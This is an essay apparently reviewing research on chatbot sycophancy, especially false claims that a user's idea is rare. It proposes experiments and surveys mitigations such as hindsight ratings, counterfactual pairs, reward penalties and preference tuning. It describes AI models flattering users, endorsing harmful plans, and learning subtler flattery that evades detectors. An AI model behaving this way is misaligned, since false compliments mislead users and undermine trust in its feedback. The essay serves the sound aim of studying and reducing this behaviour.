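D is 1 if the claim is in the left answer and −1 if it is in the right. W is 1 if the claim is warranted and 0 if it isn't. O is 1 if raters are judging an answer to their own message and 0 if they are third parties. The term p accounts for any general tendency to choose the left answer.

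| Coefficient | Meaning | Invented value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b₀ | Third parties' preference for a false claim | −0.10 |
| b₁ | How much more third parties like the claim when it is true | +0.40 |
| b₂ | How much more users like a false claim than third parties do | +0.30 |
| b₃ | How much more, or less, the truth of the claim matters to users than to third parties | −0.30 |

With these values, third parties choose a false claim 47.5 per cent of the time and a true one 57 per cent. Users choose a false claim 55 per cent of the time and a true one 57 per cent, so they like hearing that their idea is rare almost regardless of whether it is. The sum b₀ + b₂ measures users' preference for false claims. If it is above zero, their ratings reward false claims that they are exceptional, beyond any reward for praise.

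A small b₁ could mean that raters don't care whether the claim is true, or that they don't know how many people had the same thought. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some raters the count before they choose.

### How many judgements it would take

A preference of 53 per cent is worth detecting, because training can amplify it a great deal. The usual formula for the number of judgements needed to distinguish it from 50 per cent is

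n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) / 0.03]² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With 1,100 comparisons, 53 per cent is two standard errors above 50, but the experiment would still miss a true preference of that size about half the time. By the same formula, the human test of sycophancy by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which had 85 usable pairs, would reliably detect only a preference of about 65 per cent or more.

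The 2,200 judgements must be untied. They must also be independent, and repeated judgements by one person are not. Someone who hates flattery will vote against it every time. If each rater makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95 and the experiment needs about 4,300 untied judgements. If raters call 30 per cent of pairs ties, it needs about 6,100 judgements in all. Judgements of the same message by different raters are also correlated. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) handles a similar overlap by calculating standard errors that allow for both participants and the considerations a chatbot raised.

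All this is for a single combination, such as users judging false claims. Detecting a 3-point difference between users and third parties would take about 4,400 independent judgements from each group. That is large but not unreasonable, since participants in *PRISM-X* made about 2,000 first-reply choices in sessions averaging 52 minutes.

### Would the compliment fit someone else?

The choices would show whether people like uniqueness claims, but not whether they think the claims are about them in particular. A swap test based on the Barnum experiments could check this. Each participant would read two claims presented as descriptions of them, such as "You see possibilities that most people miss". The chatbot would have written one for them and the other for someone else who did the same task. Participants would rate how well each claim describes them without knowing about the swap. If they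 rate the borrowed claims as highly as the originals, the claims feel personal without containing any information about the person. The researchers would have to leave out claims that mention details of the idea, which would reveal the swap, and explain the deception afterwards.

The researchers could ask only half the participants whether the claim would also fit most other people, and see whether the question changes their ratings. Dickson and Kelly's review suggests it might.

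People may also accept whatever a researcher shows them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On a fifth of trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91 per cent of these 200 trials, the participant did not report the switch. The swap test should therefore include borrowed remarks that contain no flattery. If these feel just as personal as the borrowed compliments, flattery doesn't explain why the compliments feel personal.

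The sample would need to be fairly large. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 14 of 23 participants picked their own AI-written profile over its opposite. That is not significantly better than guessing, but in a sample that small, at least 17 would have had to pick their own for the result to be significant.

Researchers could detect some false claims without asking anyone how they feel. They could give the chatbot work on the same task from 1,000 randomly chosen people and count how many it tells "Very few people are as good at this as you." If readers take "very few" to mean at most 10 per cent, no more than 100 of these claims can be true. A chatbot that says it to 400 people is wrong about at least 300 of them, even if nobody can tell which ones. This method doesn't work for claims about ideas, because everyone can have an idea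 that few others have had.

### Self-views and second thoughts

To separate self-enhancement from self-verification, the researchers need to know what participants already think of themselves. A few days before the task, participants could estimate what percentage of people they outperform at coming up with ideas. The researchers would then add an interaction between this estimate and the claim to the regression. A clear interaction would suggest that self-verification plays a part.

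Participants should judge the same pairs again about a week later, both because the pleasure of a compliment may fade and to measure how much of each choice is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases. Preferences will often be slight when two answers differ by one sentence.

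Suppose each choice has a 20 per cent chance of going the wrong way at random. People would then agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, as they did in that study. If 55 per cent of raters really prefer the uniqueness claim, the share who choose it would be

0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53 per cent

A reward model learns from the choices people make, so the 53 per cent figure is a better guide to what it would learn than the 55 per cent figure, which measures what people like.

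Noise of this kind can't explain a drop in one direction. If users choose the claim less often after a week but third parties don't, the pleasure has probably worn off. The third parties are an important control because the stability of people's answers depends on the question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 404 people through at least three sessions and found their answers were less stable on scenarios they considered harder.

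### Testing models with the same pairs

Researchers can use a reward model to score every answer in the experiment, then calculate the average score gap between the uniqueness claim and the equally strong compliment, separately for true and false claims. If the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, these gaps are comparable with the regression results. But a reward model usually has no information about who cast each vote, so if it is trained on votes from both users and third parties, its scores will reflect a mixture of their preferences.

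An AI judge can choose between the answers directly, and should see each pair in both orders. Asking it to simulate the user would not replace real users. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and actual conversations, and it identified their favourite of the four chatbots 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 per cent of the time. The position of the answers on the screen also influenced the simulated users much more than it did real participants.

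Deciding what counts as a good score is harder. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat human choices as the ideal, so a perfect model has no miscalibration and about the same skew as people. This makes sense if the aim is to predict people's choices, but not if those choices are biased. If users choose false uniqueness claims 55 per cent of the time, a reward model that matches them would pass the test and still train the chatbot to flatter.

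A better target for the score gap would depend on whether the claim is true. If the claim is false, the gap should be zero or negative, whatever raters prefer. If it is true, the gap could follow the choices of third-party raters who know how many people had the idea.

This overrules users who enjoy flattery, which is a reasonable objection when it comes to warmth and encouragement, since those are largely matters of taste. But an answer can provide both without making a false claim about other people. Users' approval also seems to be a poor guide to how reliable a chatbot is. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) randomly assigned people to versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. Participants found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet in a separate test with repeated pushback, that version's accuracy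 was 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the model without special instructions. In an experiment where 198 people revised their own emails with the chatbot's feedback, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

Developers who treat human choices as the target must also decide whose choices count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from another dataset, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They have not shown that removing such raters produces better reward models. Still, keeping every rater is also a choice of target, and a reward model trained to ignore false compliments may well look worse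 if it is judged by how often it agrees with users.

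## How can the bias be removed from training, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce the bias by changing who rates and when, editing the ratings, correcting the reward model or AI judge, or adjusting the chatbot itself. Most published tests of these methods measure whether the chatbot agrees with or validates users, and a few also include praise. None measures whether a chatbot stops falsely telling users they are unique while still giving them the praise they deserve.

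### Collecting different ratings

The simplest change would be to take votes from third parties instead of the people who receive the compliments. Third parties seem less swayed by flattery. The conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who rate answers to their own prompts suggests the same, but they have not tested it by training models on both kinds of votes.

Adding more raters of the same kind would not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so agreement checks will not remove it. Majority voting can strengthen a shared bias. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the flattering answer, a majority of three will choose it 65 per cent of the time.

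Developers could also ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. Such a chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution, because the shopper gives the rating before finding out. They simulated what happens next, told the rater whether the purchase met the shopper's needs, and only then asked which conversation was better. In training, a language model played the shopper. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot promised, so it gains nothing by making false promises.

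Two hundred people then shopped with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction before the outcome | Satisfaction after the outcome | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Honest advice barely reduced users' immediate satisfaction, though this test did not involve praise. Neither did a separate sycophancy benchmark, on which the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667 (lower is better).

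A false compliment rarely has a consequence as clear as ending up with a television that has the wrong resolution. Developers could make the falsehood clear by telling raters, after their first vote, that 310 of 400 other people had the same idea, for example, and then asking them to vote again. Raters who still prefer the response that calls the idea rare would at least know that the claim is false.

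### Reweighting and relabelling

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose balancing preference data before training, so that pressure to agree is not concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting. They did not train a model on rebalanced data, and their results suggest that giving those cases more weight could make the bias worse. Extra weight would help in Community Alignment, where raters slightly disfavoured agreeing with wrong moral claims, but in Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured it, extra weight would teach a reward model to side with users when they are wrong.

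Changing the labels avoids this problem. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. They used this pattern to find the harmful examples and relabel them. The change improved safety by 37 per cent on a standard test of reward models, without reducing overall performance.

Doing the same for flattery is harder because their method found no feature for praise in any of its seven datasets, so a developer would need a separate classifier to find the flattering answers. Reversing the votes is also crude. A rater may have chosen a flattering answer for its better advice, and reversing that vote would teach the reward model to prefer worse advice. Deleting the false claim from the winning answer and keeping the vote would avoid this, but the reward model would only stop rewarding the claim, not learn to penalize it.

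### Correcting the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a method called counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial pairs in which an unwanted feature always loses. For sycophancy, it works as follows:

1. Label both answers in each existing pair, and select the pairs in which neither answer is sycophantic.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to make it sycophantic, while changing as little else as possible.
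3. Add a new pair in which the original winner beats the rewritten loser.
4. Mix the new pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, to limit side effects, and train the reward model further.

They applied this to all five features in their study. Average miscalibration, meaning how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Miscalibration for sycophancy rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent.

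The gap between the reward models' choices and people's choices grew because the method only trains models to choose the sycophantic answer less often. The reward models already chose it slightly less often than people did, so training on the new pairs moved them further away. It would probably have moved AI judges closer, because they chose the sycophantic answer far more often than people did.

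The increase is also small. With 85 usable pairs, 3.8 points is about three pairs for each reward model, and the human raters barely agreed with one another. A developer who wants less flattery than raters do might welcome the change. The added pairs create a more serious problem for praise. The sycophantic answer loses in every one, so a reward model can't learn from them that some compliments are deserved.

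Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and subtract a penalty from its score when a detector finds the unwanted behaviour. One detector that takes little compute is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers that developers fit to examples with and without the behaviour. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, in tests where a chatbot wrote several answers and returned the one with the highest score.

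Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behaviour more common:

penalty = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / β)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × score) over answers with the behaviour, and m₀ is the same average over answers without it. In the earlier example, with nine overdone claims for every well-phrased one and β at 10, m₁ is about 15 and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is 0.27. The penalty keeps the share of answers containing a claim at 2 per cent, instead of letting training raise it to 23 per cent.

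This is a theoretical result about agreement with false beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested the formula in training. The penalty only prevents an increase, so a chatbot that makes false claims in 20 per cent of its answers before this training would continue to do so. A larger penalty would reduce false claims if the detector were good enough. Agreement is already hard to detect when a chatbot expresses it through selective framing, and a detector for false uniqueness claims must also judge whether each claim is true.

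Another approach trains the reward model to ignore a feature. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave a reward model two outputs, trained one to capture the preference for long answers and the other to be unrelated to length, and then discarded the first. Length is a good candidate because it has little value in itself. But a reward model that ignored uniqueness claims would score true and false ones alike.

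### Rubrics that separate warmth from endorsement

Some of the rubrics in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned kindness into agreement. A developer could ask the AI judge to score separate questions instead:

- Does the answer acknowledge how the user feels?
- Does it endorse anything the user said or did beyond what the evidence supports?
- Does it compare the user with other people, and does anything in the conversation justify the comparison?

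"It's understandable that you'd want to get away from that feeling" would score well on warmth and lose no points elsewhere. But if the developer adds up the scores, calling a user rare could still raise an answer's total. If it gained three points for warmth and lost two for the unjustified comparison, the answer would still be one point ahead. The developer could prevent this by capping the total score of any answer that contains such a comparison.

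Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested different rubrics, which rewarded the opposite of supportiveness, empathy and similar values. These reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point compared with a neutral rubric. Better wording alone may therefore achieve little, although the researchers used one small model and did not measure praise.

### Changing the chatbot directly

*ELEPHANT* compared several ways of making chatbots less sycophantic. Telling models to be less validating removed validation even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" made the results erratic. On general advice, GPT-4o originally validated users 56 percentage points more often than people did, and the qualified instruction widened that gap to 71 points. But the same instruction moved the model's rate of accepting the user's framing from 34 points above the human rate to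 58 points below it.

Preference tuning worked better. The researchers took questions that people had also answered and paired a chatbot answer that validated the user with one that did not. They marked as preferred whichever one matched the human answer in this respect, and trained the small model Llama 3 8B on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The table shows how much more often than people, in percentage points, the model validated users or accepted their framing. The researchers tested the tuned models only on questions kept out of training.

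| Method | Validation, general advice | Validation, user in the wrong | Framing, general advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +59 | +58 | +30 |
| Rewriting the question in the third person | +45 | +34 | +30 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | +56 | +49 | +32 |
| Preference tuning against validation | −12 | −3 | +27 |

Tuning a model against validation made it validate users who were in the wrong about as often as people do, but made it less validating than people on general advice. It barely changed how often the model accepted the user's framing, and tuning specifically to reduce that acceptance also failed.

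The newest method considers people who are affected by the user's situation but absent from the conversation. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues had a model identify three such people, then write ten varied answers. A frozen copy of the model played the user and each of these people, and vetoed any answer that took a side the person being played could not accept. The resulting preference pairs ranked answers that everyone accepted above answers that someone vetoed.

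Training on these pairs cut endorsement of harmful plans from 34.4 to 3.4 per cent on average across four models. In conflicts where Reddit users had blamed the writer, models sided with the writer 34.1 per cent of the time after training, down from 75.0 per cent. The main drawback was that the trained model more often blamed writers whom Reddit users had cleared. The pairs also worked for a model four times as large as the one that produced them, which makes the method cheaper to use.

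These tests concerned endorsement of users' actions, and a false compliment might escape the veto. If a chatbot tells someone that their thought about putting off work is rare, their friends and colleagues have little reason to object. The compliment slights the many other people who have had the same thought, but they don't appear in the user's story.

Steering is more direct: subtracting the praise direction that Vennemeyer and colleagues found should reduce praise with little effect on agreement. But that direction covers both deserved and undeserved praise, so subtracting it could remove deserved compliments too. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a similar direction for sycophancy and added it while training a model on data that encouraged the trait. As a result, training shifted the model's weights less toward sycophancy, and once they stopped adding the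 direction, the model was less sycophantic than if they had trained it without the addition. Their definition of sycophancy combined flattery with agreement.

Interventions inside a model can damage unrelated abilities. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a small add-on that turns a model's internal features up or down to fit a preference dataset. They did not test flattery. Switching off the add-on's control of style features, such as list formatting, partly restored the quality of the model's writing. In the larger of their two models, the add-on had also reduced a mathematics score from 76 per cent to zero.

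Developers can also act after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out a user's stored profile, or summarising it differently, when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement.

### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that forbid their models to flatter users. OpenAI's Model Spec has a section against sycophancy, which also tells the model not to always agree with users. When users ask for criticism of their work, the model should give constructive feedback, not just praise. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, also rules out white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. Telling someone that a common idea is rare in order to please them would break this rule.

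A rule affects a chatbot only through the example answers, rubrics and ratings that developers base on it. As described earlier, an AI judge that followed Anthropic's constitution still gave sycophancy a positive weight. A general ban on flattery also leaves the judge to decide whether "That is a rare thing to notice about yourself" is flattery or an accurate observation.

### Which pairs to add

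Examples can make that distinction clearer. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop calling the user's explanation for putting off work "rare", but to keep praising people who deserve it. These pairs, each differing by one word, would help:

| What the user did | Winning sentence | Losing sentence | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a common explanation for putting off work | "That is a useful thing to notice." | "That is a rare thing to notice." | Discourage the false claim |
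| Gave the same explanation | "That is a useful thing to notice." | "That is a brilliant thing to notice." | Prevent a switch to other excessive praise |
| Gave the same explanation | "That is a useful thing to notice." | "That is a common thing to notice." | Keep deserved encouragement |
| Found a thirty-year-old error in a published proof | "That is a rare thing to find." | "That is a useful thing to find." | Keep the true claim |
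| Found a misprint in a new mathematics textbook | "That is a useful thing to find." | "That is a rare thing to find." | Prevent a shortcut based on the subject |

Without the misprint example, a reward model could fit the data by learning that "rare" is acceptable in mathematics and unacceptable when people discuss their feelings. The developer should also include other wordings, such as "I don't often see people notice this", so that the model does not learn only to avoid the word "rare".

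The balance between true and false cases matters if the reward model cannot distinguish them. Suppose the answer containing "rare" loses in 900 added pairs and wins in 100. A model that ignores the user's message would learn a score gap of ln(100/900), about −2.2, for every use of the word. In the idealised training described earlier, with β at 10, the claim would practically disappear, even for the person who found the error in the proof. The labels should therefore depend on evidence in the conversation. If a user really is unusual but nothing in the conversation shows it, the answer without the claim should win.

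The number of added pairs need not be large. Suppose the existing data contain 10,000 votes between an answer with a false uniqueness claim and one without, and the answer with the claim won 5,500 of them. If the reward model gives every pair equal weight, adding 1,000 pairs in which the claim loses would lower its win rate from 55 to 50 per cent, and adding 3,750 instead would lower it to 40 per cent. The table assumes that 2 per cent of the chatbot's answers contain a false claim before training and that β is 10.

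| Added pairs | Win rate of the false claim | Frequency after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 3,750 | 40% | 0.04% |

Tests on new minimal pairs would show whether the chatbot had learned the distinction or had simply become less generous.

### Colder answers and subtler flattery

A chatbot that praises less could also do harm. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which praise increased people's motivation and persistence. Their SyPr score counts only excess praise, so a chatbot that never praised anyone would score perfectly. A developer who used the score in training would also need to penalize the chatbot for withholding deserved praise. Teachers of young children might reasonably want more encouragement from a chatbot than a professional would.

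Training for warmth also has drawbacks. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*). The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained in the same way to be colder mostly kept their accuracy, so further training alone does not explain the loss.

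The experiment shows that one common way of making a model warmer also makes it less reliable. It did not test praise or uniqueness claims separately, and it does not show that warm answers must be inaccurate. For example, "That is a useful thing to notice" can be both friendly and true. Warm human writing often includes tactful omissions and white lies, and a model that learns from it may pick these up along with the tone. If so, training on warm answers that correct the user might weaken the link between warmth and unreliability.

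Removing one kind of flattery can leave others in place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a comparison model to stay neutral about users' actions. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, this model told them that their feelings were valid and that the situation did not define their worth. A chatbot that developers penalise for saying "Very few people see this" might learn to say "This is the kind of question a philosopher would ask". The second sentence gives the same impression without an explicit comparison, and a detector is less likely to catch it.

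Companies may also lose users. People rate validating chatbots more highly, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that usage-based pricing and retention targets favour conversations that keep people satisfied. Users have complained about overly affirming models, and later complained when a model seemed cold. Some of those who found it cold may have missed the flattery, but others may have missed a tone that was friendly without being false.

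### Should users be able to choose?

People want different things from a chatbot, so companies could let them choose how it responds. Anderson and colleagues propose three options: a concierge that does what users ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. They also want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. In that mode, the chatbot would explain why it disagrees, and the user could overrule it. An adult who wants encouragement after a bad day may know better than the developer what will help, and unwanted guidance can make people resist good advice.

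However, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that what people choose may not be good for them. The users most drawn to a flattering mode could include those it would harm most, such as someone who already believes they have made a historic discovery. Telling users that a chatbot is sycophantic may not protect them either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning labels changed people's opinion of such a chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt they were.

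Developers could let users adjust some features of a chatbot's responses and not others. Movva and colleagues show that a reward model can learn a person's preferences for selected features only, so someone can get paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting answers that match their politics. Users could similarly choose how warm a chatbot is and how often it gives deserved praise, while any comparison with other people would still require evidence. Someone who wants a very flattering pep talk could ask for one, and would know that they had requested the praise.
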